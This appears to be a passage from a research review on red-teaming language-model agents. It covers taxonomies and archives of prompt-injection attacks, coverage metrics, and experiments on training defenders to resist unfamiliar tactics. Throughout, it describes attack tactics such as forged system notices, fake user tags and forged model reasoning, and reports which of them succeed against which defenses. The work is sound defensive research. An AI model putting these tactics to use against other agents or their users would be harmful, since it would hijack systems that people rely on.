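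Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming, by Wang and colleagues, combines the two approaches by using trained attackers to fill a MAP-Elites archive. The grid shows which kinds of attack are missing, and reinforcement learning supplies the attacks. But the grid only shows gaps in the categories its designers chose. If an attacker invents a tactic that has no cell, the program will file the attack under the nearest category, where a stronger attack of a familiar kind may replace it.

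## How should an archive of injection and spoofing attacks be organized?

Designers of jailbreak archives usually sort attacks by intended harm and style. Rainbow Teaming builds a grid from these two properties, and *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* adds encoding as a third. Neither grid records where an attack enters, because a jailbreak comes from the user.

An archive of injection attacks has to record both the place of insertion and the goal, because the category of harm gives very little information. In the bakery scenario, a recommendation of rye bread is harmless, and the user could have asked for it. It is an attack only because a stranger's email caused it. *MetaPI* (2026), which builds injection benchmarks from ordinary agent benchmarks, uses a rule based on who owns the text. If a biller changes the amount on its own invoice and the agent pays the new amount,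 the biller has only changed its own data, but if an unrelated email gets the agent to pay a different amount, that is an injection.

Two attacks in the same place with the same goal can still exploit different weaknesses, for example by forging a system notice or by imitating the agent's own reasoning. So the archive also needs to record whose authority the attacker claims.

### Six possible descriptors

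| Descriptor | What it records | Examples from the bakery scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | Whom the text pretends to come from | System, developer, user, tool, the agent's own reasoning |
| Place of insertion | Where the agent reads the text | Email, web page, file, other tool output |
| Goal | What the attacker wants the agent to do | Recommend the bread, forward a message, reveal an address |
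| Pretext | The reason the text gives for complying | A false requirement of the summary, a deadline, a favor |
| Format or encoding | The form of the text | Plain prose, a data field, another language, a cipher |
| Number of steps | How many texts or turns the attack takes | One email, or several that build on one another |

The values for claimed authority come from two papers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses the four levels of the instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) also treats the model's own reasoning as a role that an attacker can imitate.

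Some attacks don't fit these five values neatly. In a plain appeal, the bakery doesn't pretend to be anyone else. A developer could file this attack under "tool", an email's actual trust level, or add a value for attacks that claim no authority. The false administrator in GPT-Red's vending machine attack is closest to "developer", but labelers would need a guide that specifies this.

An attack can also claim two authorities at once. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a planted document contains forged reasoning followed by a forged system rule. One solution is to label the attack by the claimed source of the instruction the attacker wants the agent to carry out, which here is the system.

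Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, avoid this choice by labeling pieces of text instead of whole attacks. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, has six classes:

- manipulating the instruction itself, for example by canceling earlier ones
- forging structure, such as role tags or tool results
- obfuscating the text
- social engineering
- inventing a scenario or role for the model
- constraining the form of the answer

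They treat the place of insertion and the goal as separate properties, like the axes of a grid. Among 4,663 templates from existing benchmarks, the median template used two classes. Instruction manipulation appeared in 99% of the templates, so it would be nearly useless for sorting attacks.

PIAtlas records how an attack claims authority but not whose authority it claims. For example, it classifies an attack that poses as the user as social engineering if the attack is written in ordinary prose, and as forged structure if it uses a fake user tag. An archive could store both the PIAtlas class and whose authority the attack claims.

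The archive can take its values for place and goal from GPT-Red's environments. There, the attacker may write in web pages, emails, calendar entries, function outputs, local files or images, and its goals include leaking private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Direct injections need different values. In IH-Challenge, the attacker fills an empty slot in a less trusted message and tries to make the defender break a rule, for example by using a banned word. In one family of tasks, the attacker makes a harmless request look forbidden and wins if the defender refuses it.

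Pretext and format also matter to human attackers. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,000 attack templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition to hijack a defended email assistant. They found obfuscation in 69% of these templates, compared with 5% of benchmark templates, and social engineering in 67%, compared with 29%. But only about 2% of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition succeeded, so these percentages measure how often people tried each technique rather than how often it worked.

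The number of steps would be less useful for GPT-Red, which usually changes a single tool response. The method used to find an attack isn't a good descriptor either, because hand-designed rules and optimization could produce the same text, and a defender would respond to it in the same way. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) divides 37 papers on injection attacks by which of these two methods they use, which is a sensible way to sort papers.

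### Existing systems that come close

A limited search of the literature found no quality-diversity archive built for prompt injection. *T-MAP* keeps 64 prompts for attacking tool-using agents, but it sorts them by risk category and attack style. CoDeL's search tree records where each injection went and which method it used, but it is meant to guide the search, not to keep the best attack of each kind.

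*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that adapts injections to a particular agent and its defenses. It searches for attacks on one combination of injection place and attacker goal at a time. The goal may be to make the agent use a tool the user didn't ask for, or to use a legitimate tool with inputs the attacker chose. A language model reads a leaderboard of earlier attempts, analyzes why some did better, and writes a new one. Saving the most successful attack for each combination would produce an archive with two descriptors, place and goal. But the leaderboard ranks attacks only by success, so all the saved attacks could use the same tactic.

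### The arithmetic of a 120-cell grid

With five claimed authorities, four places and six goals, the grid has 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 cells. A seventh goal, such as weakening a security setting, adds 5 × 4 = 20 cells, while a sixth authority adds 24 and a fifth place adds 30.

Adding cells changes coverage even when the attacks stay the same. If 90 of the 120 cells are filled, coverage is 75%. With the seventh goal, the grid has 140 cells and coverage falls to 64%. Researchers can therefore compare coverage only between archives with the same grid.

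Using all six descriptors as axes would make the grid too large. Authority, place and goal give 120 cells. Adding five pretexts, four formats and two values for the number of steps would multiply that by 40, to 4,800. At 30 attempts per cell, testing the full grid would take 144,000 episodes instead of 3,600. A more practical archive would use only authority, place and goal as axes and store the other three descriptors as labels on each attack.

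Even the smaller grid can make an attacker look more varied than it is. In GPT-Red's training, the program chooses the place and the goal before the attacker writes anything, so an attacker that always forged system notices could fill 4 × 6 = 24 cells, or 20% of the grid, with a single tactic. To detect this, researchers could count how many of the five claimed authorities work for each combination of place and goal. This attacker would score one out of five every time.

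### Why a cell may be empty

An empty cell in the archive may represent a combination that is impossible, untested or well defended against. Mitra's map of jailbreaks uses the same dark color for combinations that the search never tried and those that the target consistently refused. A developer would need to tell the two apart, because only the untested combinations need more attacks.

Suppose the agent in the test environment has no tool for deleting files. The goal of deleting a file is then impossible in all 20 of its cells. Suppose also that every file the agent reads is an invoice belonging to the biller. By *MetaPI*'s rule, using one of these files to change the payment amount isn't an injection, whichever authority the text claims, so five more cells are impossible. The whole grid might look like this:

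| State of the cell | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| Contains a sufficiently successful attack | 57 |
| Impossible in this environment | 25 |
| Untested | 18 |
| Tested without finding a sufficiently successful attack | 20 |

Coverage is 48% of all cells, 60% of possible cells and 74% of tested cells. All three figures are correct, but readers can see only from the full table that 18 cells still need testing.

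A cell also needs enough attempts before anyone can call it well defended. If attacks in a cell worked 10% of the time, there would be a 0.9²⁹ ≈ 5% chance of 29 failures in a row. So 29 failures are fairly good evidence that the current attacker's success rate in that cell is below 10%, but weak evidence that no attack works. If 2% of attacks worked, as in the human competitions, all 29 would still fail 56% of the time. A stronger attacker might also succeed where the current one fails.

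### Four tests for a descriptor

No standard tests for injection descriptors appear to exist, so the four below are a proposal. A good descriptor should be independent of success, easy to label consistently, under the attacker's control, and linked to different failures in the defender.

Independence means that an attack's label must not depend on whether the attack works. Samvelyan and colleagues describe quality-diversity search as using one function to measure an attack's quality and another to assign its descriptor. Success rates can still differ between labels. For example, forged system notices may work better than invented tool results, as long as the labels are based on the attacks themselves.

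Ye and colleagues' role probes fail this test, although they seem ideal for measuring claimed authority. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. In 1,000 attempts to use an injected web page to make an agent leak a file, attacks in the group with the lowest "user" scores succeeded 2% of the time, and those in the highest group succeeded 70% of the time. An archive sorted by this score would mostly separate weak attacks from strong ones. The score also depends on the defender's activations, so an attack could move to another cell whenever the defender's weights changed.

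The best evidence that attacks can be labeled consistently comes from PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label the templates and quote the words that justified each label. On 300 records, its labels matched the first author's with an F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the 34 finer techniques. Part of that agreement is easy to achieve because nearly every attack manipulates the instruction, and giving every benchmark template that label alone would score about 0.68. The result is still good, but the first author was the only human labeler and also helped design the taxonomy, so the test doesn't show whether other people would agree. The test also doesn't cover claimed authority, which PIAtlas doesn't label separately.

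An attacker controls a descriptor if it can produce a requested value without changing the attack's goal. Developers could test this by requesting each value 100 times and checking how often the result gets the right label. Claimed authority should be easy to control, because Ye and colleagues wrapped the same command in 212 templates that declared different sources. Length was hard to control in Mitra's archive, where a fixed template largely determined it. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, the search sets both descriptors first and then makes the corresponding edit, so it controls them directly.

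Finally, the descriptor should separate attacks that exploit different weaknesses. To test whether claimed authority does this, developers could train five copies of a defender, each against attacks with a different one of the five values, and then attack every copy with all five. If training against forged developer messages also stopped forged system notices, and vice versa, the two values could share a cell.

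Ye and colleagues' jailbreak experiments show how to run a smaller version of this test. They inserted forged reasoning into harmful requests, then rewrote it so that it made the same argument but no longer sounded like the target model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing plausible justifications with absurd ones lowered the rate only from 63% to 60%. At least for this tactic, an archive should therefore record whether an attack imitates the model's reasoning, but not how plausible its argument is.

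### Can a program learn the descriptors?

Instead of relying on hand-made descriptors, a program could group attacks by their embeddings.

Damianakis and Psounis tested this on their 4,663 templates. They removed the attackers' requests, divided the embeddings into 33 clusters, and compared the clusters with the PIAtlas labels. In the scores below, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match.

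| How the templates were grouped | Agreement with PIAtlas labels |
|---|---|
| Clusters from the Qwen3 embedding model | 0.26 |
| Clusters from F2LLM, another embedding model | 0.36 |
| Benchmark that each template came from | 0.40 |
| Clusters from F2LLM, instructed to represent how an attack is built | 0.51 |

Without an instruction, both embedding models did worse than grouping attacks by benchmark. Adding the instruction helped, but the clusters still depended heavily on each benchmark's wording. Two templates with the same techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different benchmarks, compared with 15% for random pairs. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that the clusters follow how attacks are built, but this is true only within a benchmark.

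One tactic could therefore fill several cells of an archive if two attackers phrased it differently. The problem might be smaller with a single attacker, whose attacks share a vocabulary. But even within a benchmark, templates with different techniques shared a cluster 39% of the time, so the archive could also discard a new tactic because it resembled an old one.

An archive can also group attacks by which defenders they beat. Four frozen defenders would give 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the nine that Wallace and colleagues used to test whether attacks transfer would give 512. These groups are linked to differences between defenders, but they depend on whether attacks succeed and take many episodes to measure. If an attack works half the time on each of four defenders, trying it once on each is equally likely to produce any of the 16 patterns. Twenty tries on each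 of nine defenders would take 180 episodes per attack.

Records of which defenders each attack beats would be more useful for checking hand-made descriptors than for replacing them. Two cells may not need to be separate if their attacks always beat the same defenders, and a single label may cover more than one tactic if the attacks in its cell beat very different defenders.

### How a fixed grid can miss forged reasoning

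Suppose a developer built a grid from the four levels in IH-Challenge (system, developer, user and tool), four places and six goals. None of its 96 cells would be for forged reasoning. A labeler forced to choose might file such an attack under "system" because it is written to look highly trusted. If that cell already held a forged system notice that worked 80% of the time, the program would discard forged reasoning that worked 60% of the time. The archive could fill all 96 cells without keeping any examples of forged reasoning.

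A defender can have the same gap. Guo and colleagues tested their hierarchy training on held-out attacks that included fake system messages, and the model resisted them better than it had before training. That result doesn't show how the model would respond to forged reasoning. GPT-5.1 had also learned to follow the instruction hierarchy, yet forged reasoning nearly always worked on it in OpenAI's test.

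PIAtlas classifies forged reasoning broadly, as a fabricated conversation turn under forged structure. Damianakis and Psounis would add a new class only for an attack that works through a new mechanism, doesn't fit an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources, and calls for a different defense. These rules keep the taxonomy small, but an archive with one cell per class could lose forged reasoning because it shares a class with other attacks.

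Ye and colleagues' injection experiment suggests that a class-level archive could hide large differences in success rate. They planted a fake user command in a web page, either alone or with forged reasoning to support it. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models and 26% on one. With forged reasoning, it succeeded in 56% to 70%. If the fake command carried a user tag, both versions would count as forged structure, and a class-level archive would not distinguish them.

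Labeling by visible structure might also miss some forged reasoning. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, passages of a model's reasoning got an average "own reasoning" score of 85% with the correct tags and 83% without tags. An attacker can therefore imitate reasoning through style alone, so the labeling guide should cover both style and tags.

The archive could store unfamiliar tactics under an "other" value for claimed authority. This would add 24 cells to the 120-cell grid, and each should hold several attacks, because attacks labeled "other" may have nothing in common. People could regularly review these cells for attacks that belong together, using embedding clusters and patterns of defender failure. If they added a new authority, they would have to relabel the stored attacks. They would also need a log of rejected attacks, because the archive would not otherwise keep forged reasoning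 that had competed with a system notice for the same cell and lost.

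## Does more varied attack training make a defender resist unfamiliar attacks?

Diversifying an attacker helps a defender resist unfamiliar attacks only if the attacks become more varied, that variety is included in the defender's training, and the defender learns something that extends beyond the tactics it practised on. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
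|---|---|
| The attacker finds more tactics | A count of the tactics that work, at a stated success rate and with equal numbers of attempts |
| The defender trains on more tactics | The share of training episodes that use each tactic, and how often those episodes give a training signal |
| The defender resists tactics it never met | Attack success for tactics that the researchers kept out of training |

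An attacker might find ten tactics but use forged system notices for 95% of its attacks, so the defender rarely trains on the other nine. Even a defender that trains equally on all ten might learn a separate defence against each, none of which helps against an eleventh. The coverage results for Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming and *CoFiBreak* show only how varied the attacks were, not whether training on them helps a defender, because the models under attack stayed fixed.

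### How an average can hide an unfamiliar tactic

The following invented figures describe a defender tested on 100 attacks for each of 11 tactics. Its training covered every tactic except forged reasoning.

| Tactics | Test attacks | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tactics used in training | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 50 (5%) |
| Forged reasoning, held out | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
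| All 11 | 1,100 | 220 (20%) | 110 (10%) |

Average attack success has halved, but an attacker who knows about forged reasoning still succeeds 60% of the time. The apparent improvement also depends on the test set. If half of the test attacks used forged reasoning, the average would fall only from 38% to 32.5%. Researchers therefore need to report success for each tactic.

### An experiment that would isolate variety

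To test whether variety itself helps, researchers would change the mix of tactics and keep everything else the same. Suppose they have eight tactics and leave two out of training. They train one broad defender on 1,000 attacks from each of the other six tactics, and six narrow defenders, one per tactic, on 6,000 attacks each. All seven get the same user tasks, attacker goals and number of updates. The researchers also choose the attacks so that those in every training set succeed equally often against the original model, say 40% of the time.

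They then attack all seven defenders with the two held-out tactics. Repeating this with four non-overlapping pairs would hold out each of the eight tactics once. With three random seeds, this would require 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 training runs, which would take a lot of compute but is feasible with small models.

The first version of the experiment should use fixed collections of attacks instead of co-training. In co-training, each attacker would adapt to its own defender, so the attacks would soon differ in strength as well as variety. Even with fixed collections, a defender trained on only one tactic may master it early and get little training signal from the remaining attacks. Variety could help by keeping that signal going for longer, so researchers should record how many episodes still provide one.

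The tactics held out for testing must be new to the defender. A forged developer message, for example, is much like the forged system notices a model may have seen in training. The test attacks must also be strong, which means optimizing them against each finished defender with the same budget. Finally, there must be enough test scenarios to tell the defenders apart. If attacks succeed 60% of the time against one defender and 50% against another, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points with 100 scenarios per defender and 3.5 with 400.

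### What existing tests leave out

Many tests of unfamiliar attacks change only the wording. *TRACER* (2026), which trains models to resist indirect injection, tests them on new mathematics problems with templates and paraphrases absent from training. Success on the new paraphrases shows that the model did more than memorize strings. But the training and test attacks deliberately share families, so that the experiments can vary how an attack reaches the model. The paper therefore claims robustness to known or family-matched attacks, not arbitrary ones.

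*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a system prompt. These attacks are closest to direct injection. In each of four rounds, the researchers removed one whole attack family from training and validation, then tested the detector on it. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the attacks in one held-out family and all of those in the other three, with no false alarms.

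This is the right protocol, but a detector has an easier job than a defender because it doesn't have to complete a user's task. All four attack families also try to extract the system prompt, so AdvGuard could detect that shared goal whatever the tactic. Every round trains on three families, so the test doesn't compare broad training with narrow training.

### Why PISmith's broader data is a different result

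Yin and colleagues found that more varied training data made their injection attacker, PISmith, stronger. They trained it on 300 examples, 100 from each of three datasets, instead of the original 100 from one dataset. Its single-attempt success rate against Meta-SecAlign-8B, averaged over the same 13 sets of tasks, rose from 87% to 99%. The attacker could already break practically every scenario within ten attempts, so only the single-attempt rate had room to improve.

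This result concerns the attacker's training. Meta-SecAlign's weights stayed fixed, so no defender was trained on the broader data. That data also added variety in tasks rather than tactics, and the number of examples tripled at the same time.

The two added datasets were also among the 13 test sets, but this explains only part of the 12-point gain. PISmith already succeeded 61% of the time on one and 91% on the other, so raising both to 100% would add (0.39 + 0.09) / 13 ≈ 4 points to the average. The attacker must also have improved on other tasks.

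Broader data had a larger effect on attacks against agents. PISmith first trained on office tasks from AgentDojo, and 24% of its attempts against GPT-5-nano succeeded across the benchmark. Adding coding tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work, raised this to 52%. This again increased both the amount and the variety of training data, so their effects can't be separated.

To learn whether training against the broader attacker makes a defender more resistant, researchers would have to train a separate defender on each attacker's injections and compare the two on held-out tactics. The earlier comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer suggests that the stronger attacker might not produce the more resistant defender.

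### How training budgets change the ranking of attackers

A comparison of attackers can also depend on how many times each one can run the defended agent. Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive injection methods, including PISmith and RL-Hammer, and allowed each method as many runs as AutoDojo uses in six iterations. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent.

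| Defense | AutoDojo | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter, which removes injected instructions | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard, which screens incoming text | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls | 7.7% | 5.1% |

AutoDojo was the strongest attack against every defense except DRIFT, though it tied with PISmith on ROPE. But attackers trained by reinforcement learning normally train on far more runs. PISmith's published schedule for AgentDojo uses 280 pairs of tasks, with 16 attacks on each pair in each of ten passes, for a total of 44,800 runs. If each of AutoDojo's six iterations ran all 389 test cases once, it would use about 2,300 runs.

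When Ma and colleagues trained PISmith and RL-Hammer on their longer, published schedules, both improved against nearly every defense, PISmith substantially. AutoDojo was still the strongest against eight defenses. The longer training changed the gaps between the methods more than it changed which one came first.

Even the matched comparison was unequal in some ways. It counted runs of the defended agent but not the attacker's computation. AutoDojo uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write its injections, while PISmith trains a 4-billion-parameter model. AutoDojo also starts from attacks that two of its rivals produced.

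The attacker's practice budget matters just as much when researchers test a defender on a held-out tactic. Suppose the tactic succeeds 5% of the time after 2,000 practice runs and 40% after 40,000. Researchers who stopped at 2,000 runs would wrongly conclude that the defender had generalized. Weak tests can be misleading. For example, PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard injections, but AutoDojo's adapted ones succeeded against it 28% of the time.

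### Other ways a defender can look more robust

Attacks often become stronger and more varied at the same time. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), a jailbreak study, trains Llama-3-8B on simulations of the internal activations that jailbreaks produce. When the program searched for simulations that were hard to resist, they covered more of the activations from every family of real jailbreaks, and the model's safety improved faster. Without this search, coverage stayed low and safety soon leveled off. The search made the simulations harder to resist and also increased their coverage, so either change could explain the improvement. The ARLAS comparison of training with and without a pool of past attackers has the same problem.

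The benefit of more training data can also be mistaken for the benefit of more variety. A defender trained on 1,000 attacks from each of six tactics sees six times as many attacks as one trained on 1,000 attacks from a single tactic. A fair comparison needs a less varied training set of the same size, which Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuning experiment did not include.

A defense can also stop attacks by blocking everything. Yin and colleagues tested several kinds of defense against PISmith and found none that both resisted it and preserved performance on ordinary tasks. On an agent based on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard injections to zero, but the agent's completion rate on tasks with no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A trained defender that learned to refuse everything would also stop attacks at the expense of ordinary tasks.

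Some defenders resist an injection only because they have become too incompetent to carry it out. Suppose a model obeys 25% of injections and can complete the necessary tool calls 80% of the time, so 20% of attacks succeed. If training cuts that completion rate to 40%, attack success falls to 10%, even though the model still obeys 25% of injections.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) warns that a model can overfit to the topics in its injection training and cut short its reasoning on unfamiliar ones. A defender that does this might seem to resist unfamiliar attacks. Researchers can check for this problem by testing the defender on ordinary tasks unlike those in its training. The paper compares the accuracy of injection-trained models with that of the original models on reasoning problems that contain no attack.

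The user tasks also need to match. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything, and in 54.2% of cases where the user told the agent to do whatever some outside text required. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but a defender tested on more fully specified requests could easily look more robust.

### Could a few strong attacks teach a general rule?

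Varying the tactics might matter less than the experiment above assumes. A defender that learned never to follow instructions in an email would resist forged notices, invented tool results and forged reasoning, even if it had trained against only one of them.

The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, an injection study. They started from the recipe for Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injected one. That recipe also discourages the model from moving far from the original model's behavior on injected inputs, which is a problem because the original model obeys injections. Chen and colleagues changed the reference to

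target(answer | injected input) = original(answer | clean input)

In the bakery scenario, the target is the summary the original model would write if the email contained only the opening hours. It is the same whichever tactic the attacker uses.

They also replaced Meta-SecAlign's fixed templates with stronger attacks. For each training example, a search method called PAIR tried 240 injections against the current defender and kept the best. They then tested the defender with three attack methods not used in training. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B.

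| Attack method | Attempts per scenario | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 800 | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| TAP, a tree search | 800 | 84.6% | 12.2% |
| PISmith | 10 | 95.1% | 7.0% |

The model averaged 47.5% on six benchmarks without attacks, compared with 46.9% before any injection training, so lost ability doesn't explain these results. Training on the stronger attacks with the old objective accounted for part of the improvement, cutting attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5. The new objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

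The defender also did well on tasks unlike those in its training. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections found against Llama, with no examples of agents using tools. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, genetic search succeeded against it 8.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. We would expect this result if the defender had learned a general rule about sources.

But an unfamiliar attack method may use a familiar tactic. PAIR's attacker had instructions to propose diverse injections, and one of its training attacks combines a forged system note with a made-up task requirement. Genetic search and TAP could easily find the same combination. The experiment therefore shows that training on one search method can protect against others, but not that training on one tactic can protect against other tactics.

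The defender's rule is also simpler in this setting than in many real ones. The program puts all untrusted text in a separate, labeled part of the input, and the defender should never follow instructions there. The full instruction hierarchy is harder to follow, because a model must obey some lower-ranked instructions and reject others. Chen and colleagues exclude direct injections, where this distinction matters most.

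A label alone doesn't teach the rule. Meta-SecAlign has one too, but Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LocalAlign*, found that hand-written injections succeeded against it 1.4% of the time on tasks like those in its training and 45% of the time on questions about scientific papers from the Qasper dataset. They suspected that the injected goals in its training were too easy to reject. For example, if the correct answer is "true," a model can learn to reject an injection that asks for the product of two numbers without learning to reject one that leads to "false."

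They therefore generated injections whose answers were wrong but close to the right one. In the bakery scenario, an injection might ask for the closing hours instead of the opening hours. An ablation on Llama-3.1-8B compared these injections with the usual training goals, using hand-written attacks.

| Test | Usual goals | Goals close to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 24.0% | 8.0% |
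| Qasper | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| InjecAgent, tasks with tools | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 14.1% | 0.0% |

The ablation varied what the injections asked for, not the number of tactics, so it shows that well-chosen training examples can improve resistance on unfamiliar tasks without a wider range of tactics. The rule the model learned still failed against some attacks. PISmith succeeded 25.5% of the time on HotpotQA and Qasper, compared with 65.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model's score on an instruction-following test also fell from 80.3% before any injection training to 73.9%, although Meta-SecAlign had already lowered it to 75.2%.

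*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* shows that a defender can also learn different things from the same attacks, depending on the training method. The training set contained only two kinds of injection, plain commands and forged completions of the user's task. One method trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the injection. The other, activation consistency training, matched the model's internal activations just before it began to answer to those it would have had without the injection.

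On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against the model trained on answers and 29.6% against the one trained on activations. When the researchers trained an attacker against each model, using another benchmark, the order reversed: attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the model trained on answers and 37.0% against the one trained on activations. Training on answers seems to have taught this model more about familiar attacks and less about attacks in general, although the change of benchmark may have contributed. On Gemma-4-E4B, both methods reduced the success of fixed injections to nearly zero, but neither withstood a trained attacker.

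These results support a limited version of the general-rule explanation. Training on strong attacks with a suitable objective can protect a model against many attacks absent from its training, at least when the program labels untrusted text. This training doesn't guarantee that the model learns a rule covering every forgery, as GPT-5.1's weakness to forged reasoning shows.

Researchers could test the explanation with the training set that Chen and colleagues released. They would label its injections by tactic, then build two sets of equal size and strength, one with only forged system notices and one with many tactics. Neither set would include forged reasoning. If defenders trained on the two sets resisted forged reasoning equally well, a general rule would be the better explanation. If the defender trained on the varied set did clearly better, variety would explain the difference. Reusing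 the existing injections would reduce the compute needed, and training Qwen3.6-27B on the full set took seven hours on eight processors.
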